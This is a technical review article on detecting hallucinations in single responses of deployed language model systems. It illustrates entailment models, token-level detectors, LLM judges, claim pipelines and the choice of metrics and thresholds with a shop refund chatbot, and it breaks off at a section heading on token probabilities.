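# Detecting hallucinations in individual responses of deployed language model systems

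## What it means to judge one response

A hallucination is a statement in a large language model's output that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should rest on. The term comes from human psychology, and some researchers prefer "confabulation" or "factual error". Hallucinations are usually fluent and plausible, so readers can rarely spot them by style, and organisations that use language models in customer service, healthcare or finance look for automatic ways to catch them. A detector is any method that gives a response, or part of one, a score or verdict for hallucination. Other monitoring methods track statistics across all of a system's traffic instead of judging individual responses.

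Suppose a shop runs a support chatbot and places its refund policy in the model's prompt. The policy allows returns of unused goods within 30 days of delivery and excludes sale items. A customer asks about headphones bought in a sale, and the chatbot answers: "You can return unused items within 30 days of delivery. That includes sale items. Banks usually take a few days to show a refund." Each sentence makes one claim, a statement that a checker can test on its own. The policy supports the 30-day claim and contradicts the sale-item claim. The bank claim is true, but the policy contains nothing about banks.

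A response is faithful if the source text supplied to the model supports it, whether or not that text is true. It is factual if it agrees with the facts. Factual consistency is the general term for agreement with whatever evidence the checker has chosen, and it covers both. The bank claim is factual but not faithful. If the shop cut the return period to 14 days last week and nobody updated the document, the 30-day claim is faithful but false.

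An error much like the sale-item claim led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The reply was correct that the airline offered them, but wrong that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's page on these fares, which the reply linked to, ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the case illustrates the kind of error but isn't evidence about language models in particular. A check that compared the reply with the linked page would have had enough evidence to catch the error.

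### The claim that the source leaves open

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, classifies claims as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to a given body of evidence. Undetermined claims are awkward because many detectors give only two verdicts. *FaithLens* (2025), a work on detecting faithfulness errors, starts with three labels but then counts both "not attributable" and "contradictory" as hallucination. Under that rule, the harmless sentence about banks and the costly one about sale items get the same verdict. Amazon's commercial check, a feature of its model-hosting service Bedrock, is similarly strict. According to the AWS documentation, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, any new information in a response counts as ungrounded. In the default tier, even reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing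 lower the score. A business that wants its chatbot to repeat only approved text may want this, but most shops would probably welcome the sentence about banks.

The difference between the two criteria can be written out. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, define both over the separate claims in an answer. Let $u$ be the number of claims for which the reference gives too little evidence, $k$ the number that it contradicts, and $f$ the number of specific claims (a date, a name, a number) that are false. An answer then counts as hallucinated under each criterion when:

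$$\text{faithfulness:}\quad u>0$$

$$\text{factuality:}\quad k+f>0$$

An answer fails the faithfulness criterion if any claim lacks support, but it fails the factual criterion only if it contains a contradiction or a specific falsehood. The chatbot's answer fails both, but without the sentence about sale items it would fail only on faithfulness.

In practice, the choice of criterion can change a detector's verdict on many answers. Valjakka and colleagues gave the same answers to LLM judges (language models prompted to act as detectors) under differently worded instructions. In one set of 300 answers to general-knowledge questions, a human annotator had found 147 factually correct. With a faithfulness-style instruction, the judge GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of those 147. With an instruction to look for factual errors, it wrongly flagged only 40, but it missed 17 real errors, up from none.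 Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms fell only from 28 to 24, so the size of the effect depends on how a particular judge interprets a loosely worded criterion. The references in this experiment were short quiz answers, which support almost no elaboration. A full policy document would presumably settle more of the claims in a response.

Much of the literature instead calls hallucinations "intrinsic" when they conflict with the source and "extrinsic" when they go beyond it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the various classification schemes as overlapping and still unsettled, and groups extrinsic errors with factual ones. This grouping is risky because extrinsic claims can be true, like the bank claim, which goes beyond the policy.

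### Which unit, and which evidence

A verdict on the whole response labels it hallucinated because one claim in it is wrong. That is enough to block the answer, but a reviewer still has to find the error. Claim-level verdicts mark one sentence as sound, one as wrong and one as unresolved. A span is a stretch of words marked as erroneous, here "That includes sale items" or perhaps only "includes".

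Results from detectors that work on claims or spans can usually be combined into a verdict on the whole response. As Belikova and Rykov point out, going from a response-level verdict to the location of the error requires an extra step. Combining results also requires a rule, and the choice of rule affects the verdict. If a detector reports the share of supported claims, the chatbot's answer scores one in three. Splitting its first sentence into two claims (the item must be unused; the limit is 30 days) changes the score to two in four, although the wording is the same. Spans have a similar problem. Belikova and Rykov show the same prediction scoring anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence, each with its own metric. Scores for different units are therefore not comparable, even when they have the same name.

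The verdict depends on the evidence available to the detector as much as on the unit being judged. A detector that has the policy can settle the first two claims but must leave the one about banks open. If it can also retrieve web pages, it can probably confirm the bank claim, but it might also fetch an outdated copy of the policy that did allow refunds on sale items. With no evidence, it has to rely on indirect signs, such as the model's own uncertainty or disagreement among repeated answers to the same question. These signs can help indicate whether an answer is reliable, but they cannot establish what the shop's policy is.

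### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors produce a score first, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), of the American health company CVS Health, put every detector's output on a confidence scale from 0 to 1 and predict a hallucination whenever the confidence falls below a threshold $\tau$. Amazon's check works the same way. With a grounding threshold of 0.7, it treats every response that scores below 0.7 as a hallucination. A higher threshold catches more hallucinations but also blocks more sound answers. The same score can mean different things in different detectors. Amazon warns that the two tiers of its product can score the same response differently, and tells customers who switch tiers to retest their thresholds on their own data.

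Consider invented counts for 1,000 responses, where "hallucinated" means that a response contains at least one hallucination:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the true share of hallucinated responses in the traffic, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound responses that it passes, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Some papers instead report the complements, a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated, here 80 of 170, or 47%. So more than half of the flags are false alarms, even though the detector passes 90% of sound responses. With the same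 error rates, precision would be even lower if hallucinations were rarer.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.47\times 0.80}{0.47+0.80}\approx 0.59$$

It leaves out the 810 sound responses that the detector passed. It also depends on the threshold, as does every figure so far except the base rate.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks responses, without depending on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated response above a random sound one, where higher scores mean more suspicion. Suppose two hallucinated responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An operator still has to choose a threshold, and the AUROC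 doesn't show how many customers will lose a good answer at that threshold.

### Where a check can sit

When the customer sends the question about headphones, the shop's software finds the relevant passages of the policy and puts them in a prompt with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model generates a response, and the software delivers it and saves a copy in a log. An operator can run a detector before delivery, after delivery on all traffic, or on a sample of the log.

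Only a check before delivery can keep the sale-item claim from the customer. Amazon's grounding check can run at this stage. It needs the source, the question and the response, and the operator decides whether a low score blocks the response or is only recorded. Checking before delivery adds a delay, which users notice most when a chatbot shows its reply as it generates it. By default, the system holds back each portion of such a reply until the scan is complete, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. This cannot catch every problem, because some judgements need the full text. AWS notes that its separate relevance check, which tests whether a response addresses the question, may mark a streamed reply as irrelevant only after the user has received all of it.

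The timing also limits what a detector can use. When a customer has just typed a question, there is no prewritten correct answer to check the response against. Bouchard and Chauhan observe that comparison with known correct answers is mostly used in testing before launch, whereas a detector can compare a response with a source, or measure uncertainty, while the model generates it.

After responses are delivered, the shop has time to run a slower detector on every logged response. The customer will already have read the false claim, but the shop can write to correct it if somebody acts on the flag. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) distinguish guardrails, which respond to a fault by blocking or masking an answer, from alerts, which repair nothing on their own.

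Sampling takes even less work. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing language model applications, describes platforms that automatically sample and score live outputs so that staff need not read every interaction. Human reviewers can also work on a sample. Sampling is a sensible way to estimate how often the chatbot goes wrong, but it won't find most of the customers who were misled, because a random 2% sample will on average miss 98 of every 100 bad answers. Bouchard and Chauhan accept that people cannot read everything at the scale of most deployments, but think that human review of a random subset is unlikely to suffice where the risks are high. They prefer to have a detector score every response and send reviewers the doubtful ones.

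### One answer or the whole system

Judging whether the answer about headphones is wrong is a different problem from detecting whether the chatbot has changed since last month. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the second problem as change-point detection. In the simplest model, observations of the system follow one distribution, $F_0$, up to some unknown moment and another, $F_1$, after it. A monitoring rule should raise few alarms before that moment and raise one soon after it.

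An aggregate drift signal is a statistic over many inputs or outputs, such as average response length or the share of responses that a detector flags each day. Operators compare it over time to detect changes in the system. A shift in the signal is evidence that something has changed, but it does not show whether any single response contains a hallucination.

If the chatbot has misstated the rule on sale items since launch, the mistake is already part of $F_0$ and there is no change to detect. Conversely, a January sale may double the number of questions about discounted goods and shift the outputs sharply while every answer is correct. Naveed and colleagues note that operators can observe prediction drift, a shift in the distribution of a model's outputs, without any labels, but that it does not by itself establish that performance has fallen. They reserve "concept drift" for a change in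 the relationship between inputs and the right outcomes. Concept drift would occur if the shop began to refund sale items but left the old policy in the prompt. Questions and answers would look the same as before, but answers that used to be right would now be wrong. A faithfulness detector would also miss these errors, because the answers would still match the document it checks them against.

Verdicts on single responses can be combined into a drift signal, such as the share of responses flagged each day at the shop. If that share rises from 17% to 25%, the chatbot may be hallucinating more. The rise may also come from judge drift, a change in the detector's error rates over time. This can happen, for instance, when a provider replaces the model behind an LLM judge.

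## Checking a response against evidence

A detector that has a source can compare the response with it in several ways. Entailment models score pairs of passages, token-level detectors label each word, and LLM judges follow written instructions. Claim pipelines split the response into single statements and look for evidence on each. As an example, suppose each method checks the chatbot's answer about headphones against this shop policy: "Customers may return unused goods within 30 days of delivery. We do not accept returns of sale items." The answer has one sentence each on the 30-day limit, sale items and banks.

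### Entailment models and trained checkers

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Most models for this task were trained on pairs of single sentences. To use one as a detector, an operator supplies the source as the premise and the response as the hypothesis.

An entailment model can miss an unsupported sentence when it compares the two texts as wholes. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. The model assigned a 0.91 probability that the whole summary followed from the whole document. When the same model scored each summary sentence against each document sentence, the last summary sentence never scored above 0.04.

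SummaC, the method that came out of this, therefore cuts both texts into sentences and scores every pair. For the refund answer that means six runs of a small model. With invented scores, where each row is a sentence of the policy and each column a sentence of the answer, the result might be:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0.97 & 0.06 & 0.01\\0.02 & 0.01 & 0.01\end{bmatrix}$$

The simpler version of SummaC keeps the highest score in each column (0.97, 0.06 and 0.01) and averages them, which gives 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the answer fails. The column scores show which sentences lack support, but they don't show that the policy forbids one thing and doesn't mention the other. Entailment models produce a separate probability of contradiction, but Laban and colleagues found that their best model did slightly better without it.

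Averaging can hide an error. In the example with the four-sentence document, the column maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 would pass a summary with a clearly unsupported sentence. A second version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column, because a single high score may be a fluke. This version still averages over the sentences of the summary.

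Splitting the text was meant to help with long sources, because entailment models did poorly in pilot experiments on documents of 50 sentences or more. Whether it helps depends on the model. With an entailment model trained on one dataset, splitting both texts into sentences raised balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on a second dataset, the simpler version of the method scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

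It also creates a new problem, because some claims follow only from several sentences together. Suppose one sentence in the policy is "Goods with a red label are sale items" and another is "The shop takes no returns of sale items." The claim "You can't return red-label headphones" is correct, but neither sentence entails it alone. Laban and colleagues tested blocks of two neighbouring sentences as a remedy, and the trained version gained at most half a percentage point. Such blocks would not help if the two sentences were a page apart.

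*MiniCheck* (2024) deals with the same problem through training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination, such as the two about red labels and sale items. It then writes one document that contains both sentences and another that leaves one out. The claim is labeled "supported" with the first document and "unsupported" with the second, so a model cannot learn the answer from the claim's wording. A second set of examples uses real documents with their sentences removed one at a time.

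The resulting checkers take a document and a sentence and return a score between 0 and 1. If there are several documents, the highest score counts. The refund answer needs three runs, one per sentence, and each output is again "supported" or "unsupported", with contradictions counted as unsupported. The training data seems to be what helps. AlignScore, a checker that Zha and colleagues published in 2023, was trained on 4.7 million examples. Adding 14,000 of the synthetic examples raised its average balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7%. But the test sets in *MiniCheck* contain little evidence that lies far apart or in separate documents, so its remedy for inference across sentences remains largely untested in those harder cases.

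Trained checkers can also fail on material unlike their training data. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) found that AlignScore flagged too many sentences when the source was a structured data record instead of prose. They suspect it had never seen such records in training. This would matter to a shop whose chatbot answers from order data. Retraining can help. In *FISCAL* (2025), retraining a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model on synthetic financial claims raised its F1 from 59.7 to 70.5 on an outside financial benchmark.

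Several newer checkers take the same approach. *InFi-Check* (2026) trains models of about 8 billion parameters to identify the type of error as well as detect it. Of the two other successors it lists, ClearCheck changed the training method and FactCG changed the training data. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), "decision models" from companies such as Cloudflare and Perplexity now hold the top five places on the leaderboard that MiniCheck's creators started. *GauntletScore* also describes an experiment by Do Rosario and Atef (2026), who used a decision model for the claims it classified with high confidence and sent the rest to a frontier model. On 495 claims, the two models were statistically tied in accuracy but made different errors. Combining them changed the cost more than the accuracy, and the saving came from sending few claims to the frontier model, not from using confidence to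 select them.

### Token-level detectors

A token-level detector reads the source, question and response together and gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in the response a probability of being unsupported. Kovács and Recski (2025) built one, *LettuceDetect*, on ModernBERT, an encoder model, which produces a representation of each token instead of writing text. They trained it on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 responses in which people had marked the unsupported spans. During training, they scored its predictions only on the response tokens and used the source and question as context.

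For the sentence "That includes sale items", the token probabilities might be 0.35, 0.91, 0.77 and 0.62 (again invented). LettuceDetect marks tokens above 0.5 and merges neighbours into a span, here "includes sale items". A later system's default threshold of 0.8 would shrink the span to "includes". The sentence about banks would probably get high probabilities too, because RAGTruth's annotators marked baseless additions as well as conflicts, and Kovács and Recski merged all error types into one label.

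The method checks a whole answer in a single run, however many claims it contains. The two LettuceDetect models, the larger of which has 396 million parameters, process roughly 30 to 60 examples a second on one graphics processor. This speed makes the method attractive for checking answers before delivery.

Long sources are again a weakness, for a different reason. LettuceDetect accepts 4,096 tokens in total, so if the rule on sale items comes after that limit, the detector never receives it. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) notes that truncation can silently remove crucial evidence, and it trains a long-context encoder on everything the system retrieved. Longer sources take more time to check. *Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, reports that its detector takes about 125 milliseconds for a source of 4,000 tokens and 365 milliseconds for one of 16,000.

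That detector, HaluGate, also addresses the missing distinction between contradicted and merely unsupported text. It first marks spans as LettuceDetect does, then gives each span, with the source, to an entailment model. If the source entails the span, HaluGate drops the flag. Otherwise, it gives the span a severity of 4 if the source contradicts it and 2 if the source leaves it open. The sale-item claim and the bank claim would therefore get different treatment, although a span as short as "includes" gives the entailment model little to compare. vLLM also tested a single token-level model with five labels, which reached an F1 of only 21.7%, but it gives no accuracy figure for HaluGate's two steps together. vLLM estimates that the first step misses nearly half of hallucinations, and the second step cannot recover them because it can only remove flags. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose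 Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a production service that also combines span detection with entailment, and adds a step that recognises names.

Token-level detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. Huang and Lane found this in two models. One was trained on RAGTruth summaries, in which errors are rare, and it marked too little text in other collections. The other was trained on examples of which 96% contained a hallucination, and it marked too much text wherever errors were rare. They recommend, but did not test, training data that contains enough rare errors and otherwise resembles the traffic the detector will process. Producing such data synthetically is at least practical, since *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) used LettuceDetect's generator to train detectors for Danish and Icelandic,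 which LettuceDetect did not cover.

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) marks hallucinated tokens by measuring how strongly the retrieved documents influence each token in a model's internal representations. The idea is that the documents should influence a grounded token more strongly than a hallucinated one. The measurement includes influence that arrives through earlier tokens, and the result is smoothed because errors tend to run over several words. In the refund answer, the bank sentence should be easy to detect because it isn't based on the policy. The sale-item sentence may be harder, because a chatbot that misreads the rule on sale items could produce a sentence that depends heavily on the policy and is still wrong.

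### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the question, the source, the response and a rubric, which is a set of written criteria. No training is necessary, so the shop can change what counts as an error by editing the prompt. Biswas and Vernier, in *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, describe the rubric that the monitoring company Datadog developed. In outline, a prompt of this kind contains:

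- the customer's question, the policy under the heading "expert advice", and the chatbot's reply under the heading "candidate answer";
- the task of finding every claim on which the two texts disagree;
- for each such claim, a request for a quotation from both texts and for the reasoning;
- a choice of label: contradiction, unsupported claim, or agreement;
- an instruction to consider other readings and to criticise the first conclusion.

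For the refund answer, a good judge would fill in the rubric roughly like this:

| Policy | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not accept returns of sale items" | "That includes sale items" | Contradiction |
| (nothing relevant) | "Banks usually take a few days to show a refund" | Unsupported |

The label "agreement" allows the model to correct itself if it starts to list a claim as a disagreement by mistake. For example, it may start to list the 30-day claim, copy out both quotations and find that they match. Ordinary code then turns the completed rubric into a verdict. If the shop chooses to flag only contradictions, the code does not flag the bank claim.

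Datadog uses two calls per response. In the first, the judge reasons and fills in the rubric in free text. In the second, a smaller model converts the result to a fixed format. The steps are separate because forcing a model to keep to a format while it reasons can make the reasoning worse. Huang and Lane found that reasoning improved every judge they tested. Without it, the small model Qwen3-4B often marked text in responses that contained no annotated error. On those responses, its span-level F1 rose from 0.13 to 0.67 when it reasoned first. Automatically rewriting the prompt, based on five examples per task, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

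Judges still miss subtle departures from the source. If the policy requires goods to be "unused" and the chatbot accepts anything "in good condition", the phrases are similar enough that a judge can miss the difference. Huang and Lane sorted the errors that GPT-5-mini had missed and found that this kind of overgeneralisation was the most common real failure, although they relied on another language model for the sorting. They call for detectors that are more sensitive to small changes of meaning but do not test one.

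A more awkward failure occurs when the judge has learned the same falsehood as the model it is judging. The best evidence comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), in which ChatGPT wrote biographies and then judged whether the individual facts in them were true. Without a source to consult, it approved 90.1% of them, while human annotators who checked the facts against Wikipedia found support for only 58.3%. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages to the prompt lowered ChatGPT's approval rate to 65.1%.

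Leniency is another possible explanation, because even with the passages, most of ChatGPT's mistakes as a judge were approvals of unsupported facts. But a judge based on a different model, LLaMA, approved only 50.5% of the same facts without a source, which is compatible with the idea that ChatGPT had trouble detecting its own errors. These models are now several generations old, and a current judge would presumably recognise more of the false facts. It might still lack information about a particular shop's policy. If most shops accept returns of sale items, a judge without the policy will find the chatbot's claim as plausible as the chatbot did.

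Supplying the policy removes most of this danger, but the judge may still rely too much on its general knowledge, so Biswas and Vernier call the source "expert advice" and the response only a "candidate". They report results only for their whole method, so the effect of these names alone is unknown.

### Claim pipelines

Unlike the methods so far, which assume that somebody has already found the right source, a claim pipeline searches for it. The original FActScore pipeline has a language model break a response into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. It then retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact, asks a language model whether the fact is true, and reports the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Splitting matters because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts, as 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies did.

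SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites vague references in the claims and discards irrelevant claims. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) does both of these extra steps while extracting the claims. It gives the language model one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, and prompts it to extract only claims that outside evidence could confirm or refute, which excludes advice, opinions and fiction.

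Applied to the refund answer, VeriScore would work like this:

1. It extracts the claims. "That includes sale items" is useless as a search query, so with the help of the surrounding text it becomes "The shop accepts returns of sale items within 30 days of delivery".
2. It sends each claim to Google and keeps up to ten results, with their titles and short excerpts.
3. A language model compares each claim with its results and labels it supported or unsupported.
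4. The pipeline combines the labels into a score.

Two of the three claims have support if the search finds both the shop's policy and a page on bank transfers, but only one does if it finds the policy alone.

Checking a response this way takes many calls. The refund answer needs three for extraction, three for search and three for verdicts. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) found that the average response has 14 sentences and 23 claims, which takes about 60 calls and 100 seconds. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to extract and check all the claims in one call, after a search on each sentence. It is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore overall. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, but it omits about 15% of the claims that VeriScore finds and labels another 18% differently. Other successors keep the pipeline and replace parts of it. *OpenFActScore*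 (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

#### Bad splitting

Errors in extracting claims affect every later step. Song and colleagues found that FActScore had extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" without identifying the person. From a sentence about the museum at Longwood House, SAFE produced four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", so one assertion counted four times. Annotators who compared the claims extracted by SAFE and VeriScore preferred VeriScore's in 93% of cases.

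Recent language models make few outright mistakes when extracting claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand. Only one misrepresented the response, but 13 were impossible to understand out of context.

Such claims can do more harm than their number suggests. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about John Smith's position on government regulation that leaves out the topic. A search might find his opinions on AI or healthcare and lead to the verdict "false", although the original sentence was about something else. The same mistake could happen with the refund answer. If the extracted claim is "Sale items are returnable" and doesn't name the shop, a search could find many other shops where this is true. People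 find it hard to say in advance how much context is enough, so the paper proposes judging a claim by whether the missing context changes the verdict, and it uses this test to compare extraction methods.

Whether splitting helps depends on the evidence. When the document was already available, *MiniCheck* found no consistent gain from splitting sentences into atomic facts, which took two to four times as much computation. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain why. On real-world claims split by annotators, splitting improved the verdicts when each part had its own matching evidence and reliable labels. When the evidence was for the whole claim, or the labels on the parts were noisy, splitting made no difference or made the verdicts worse. For the shop, whose policy is two sentences long, splitting would mainly help locate the error. For a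 biography assembled from many pages, it may be the only way to find the evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) proposes training the splitting model to write claims that suit the particular checker being used.

A response can also mislead even when each of its claims is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that combines facts about different people named Dick Hanley. Wikipedia supports every fact, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, but a reader would think it describes one man. Any method that checks sentences one by one will miss this error, but a judge that reads the whole response might detect it.

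#### Failed retrieval

When a claim-checking pipeline labels a claim "unsupported", it often means only that the search found no evidence either way. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with the search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Because contradictions were so rare, their metric, VeriScore, counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. This is reasonable for comparing models, but an operator that blocked every unsupported claim would mostly block claims that nobody had shown to be wrong.

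Search works worst for long or complicated claims. One such claim was that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search excerpt mentioned both the animals and the period, so the claim counted as unsupported. Song and colleagues conclude that such claims need expert knowledge or a more sophisticated search. *ClaimCheck* (2025) tries a more sophisticated search with small language models. It plans its searches rather than using the claim itself as the query, then summarises and filters what it finds on the live web.

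The search source affects the result less than one might expect, at least for encyclopedic questions. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with Wikipedia to save money. Between the two versions, the number of supported claims per response correlated at 0.93 and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82. The correlation may be lower for unsupported claims because whether a claim is judged unsupported depends more on how thorough the search is.

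### Wrong or outdated evidence

Entailment models, token-level detectors and judges all treat the source as correct, so none of them can catch errors that come from an out-of-date policy document at the shop. Biswas and Vernier state this assumption and treat checking the source as a separate problem. FActScore likewise measures support against a source that the user trusts, and assumes that the source does not contradict itself.

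Even Wikipedia does not always meet this condition. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements by the search-based assistant Perplexity that annotators had marked as unsupported. In one case, Wikipedia was inconsistent and partly wrong, where a table listed one award for a film's producer but the text mentioned several. In three others, the annotators had made a mistake, typically because the information was on a page other than the person's own. In seven more, the relevant page didn't mention the claim, such as an actor's donation to charity. The absence of a claim from Wikipedia is decent evidence against a major film role but poor evidence against a donation.

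A claim pipeline with live search might find the shop's new 14-day rule on its website and catch the error, or it might find last year's page. The simple remedy, dating documents and retiring old ones, is outside the detector. The experiments above don't test this remedy because they start from a fixed source or treat whatever the search returns as evidence.

### From claims to a verdict on the response

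The rule for combining verdicts on sentences, spans or claims can matter as much as the detector. Min and colleagues illustrate this with two biographies, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and the other with 10%. Both score zero under a rule that requires every fact to be supported, which is a good reason to use percentages when comparing models. But the percentage can be misleading for a single response to a customer. If nine of ten claims are right and the tenth promises a refund that the shop will refuse, the response is 90% supported but should not be sent.

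The table applies four rules to the refund answer, to the same answer without the sale-item sentence, and to a response with nine supported claims and one contradicted claim. The policy is the only evidence used.

| Rule | Refund answer | Without sale-item sentence | Nine supported, one contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 33% | 50% | 90% |
| Pass if the share is at least 70% | Fails | Fails | Passes |
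| Fail on any claim without support | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fail only on a contradiction | Fails | Passes | Fails |

From the shop's point of view, the 70% rule gets the last two columns wrong, because it blocks a harmless remark about banks and passes a false promise. Averaging entailment scores has the same problem. If nine sentences score 0.97 and one scores 0.06, SummaC's simpler version averages them to 0.88.

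VeriScore adds another consideration, the amount of information in a response. If $S$ of $n$ claims have support, and $K$ is the number of supported claims that would count as complete, it calculates:

$$P=\frac{S}{n},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If no claim has support, the score is zero. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives the example of a response with 14 claims, six of which (43%) have support. With $K=7$, the score is 0.57, higher than the share of supported claims, because six is close to the target of seven. The measure therefore rewards a model for being informative. It would be a poor criterion for the refund chatbot, since extra correct sentences could make up for a wrong one.

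Failing a response on any error seems the natural choice when one error is costly. *Fast and Faithful* describes such a rule for token-level detectors, in which any flagged span can fail the response. But false alarms then accumulate with length. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and does so independently for each claim. The chance that it flags a response with $n$ sound claims and no errors is:

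$$1-0.95^n$$

If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 14% of correct responses with three claims, 40% of those with ten, and 69% of those with 23, the average number per response in Rajendhran and colleagues' count. In practice, false alarms within a response probably tend to occur together, for example when retrieval fails for the whole topic, which would make the true figures lower. Still, a detector that looks accurate on single claims can reject a large share of long, correct answers.

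The strict rule flags more of the responses that contain errors. If the same detector flags 80% of false claims, it will flag a ten-claim response with one false claim about 87% of the time. The increase over 80% comes entirely from false alarms on the other nine claims, so a reviewer who checks only the flagged sentences may find nothing wrong and release the response.

Counting only contradictions reduces false alarms from harmless additions and failed searches. Datadog's rubric and HaluGate's severity scores both allow this. However, an invented detail that the policy doesn't cover, such as a free courier for returns, would then reach the customer. A shop could instead give claims different weights and treat any promise about money as decisive. FActScore counts every fact equally and lists this among its assumptions.

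## Checking a response without evidence

Suppose the shop's software fails to retrieve the refund policy. The chatbot will still answer the question about sale headphones, using whatever it learned about shops in training. A detector will have no source to compare the answer with, so it has to look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer.

The signs a detector can use depend on its access to the model that wrote the response. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides detectors into three groups by this access. Black-box methods use only text. Grey-box methods also use the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. White-box methods use internal signals such as activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token.

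### Stated confidence

The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model how confident it is. The shop adds a line to the prompt that requests a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer, and flags answers that score below a threshold. This needs no extra model call. In a variant that Bouchard and Chauhan describe, the model uses one more call to rate its finished answer as incorrect (0), uncertain (0.5) or correct (1).

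Both versions depend on calibration, which means that about 80% of the answers with a stated confidence of 80% should be right. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that current models are often overconfident when they are wrong and underconfident when they are right. It attributes this partly to scoring, since a model does better by guessing if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. However, a model trained to admit ignorance may withhold answers that it could have given. The paper cites a hallucination rate of 23.4% for frontier models on medical reasoning tasks, with high stated confidence even when they hallucinated. Li and colleagues found that the value of stated confidence varied strongly between tasks and models, so the shop would have to test it on its own questions.

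### Repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) compares a response with other responses to the same prompt. The operator generates these at a non-zero temperature, which makes the choice of words partly random. The method assumes that facts the model has learned well will recur, while invented details will vary. If nine more answers all give the 30-day limit but three of them exclude sale items, the sentence about sale items is suspect. The method scores whole sentences, so it cannot mark which part of a sentence is wrong, as *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) points out.

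The comparison can be crude or careful. Counting exact matches works for one-word answers but treats "Yes, within 30 days" and "You have 30 days" as a disagreement. Bouchard and Chauhan also describe a score that uses an entailment model. If $c(a,b)$ is the model's probability that text $a$ contradicts text $b$, the confidence in response $y$, given $m$ further responses $y_1,\dots,y_m$, is:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(1-\frac{c(y,y_j)+c(y_j,y)}{2}\right)$$

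With invented contradiction probabilities of 0.02 for the six answers that agree and 0.95 for the three that don't, the confidence is 0.67.

Disagreement among replies is a poor sign of error when a question has many good answers. Ten replies to "Which headphones should I buy?" could each name a different pair and all be sensible.

### Token probabilities

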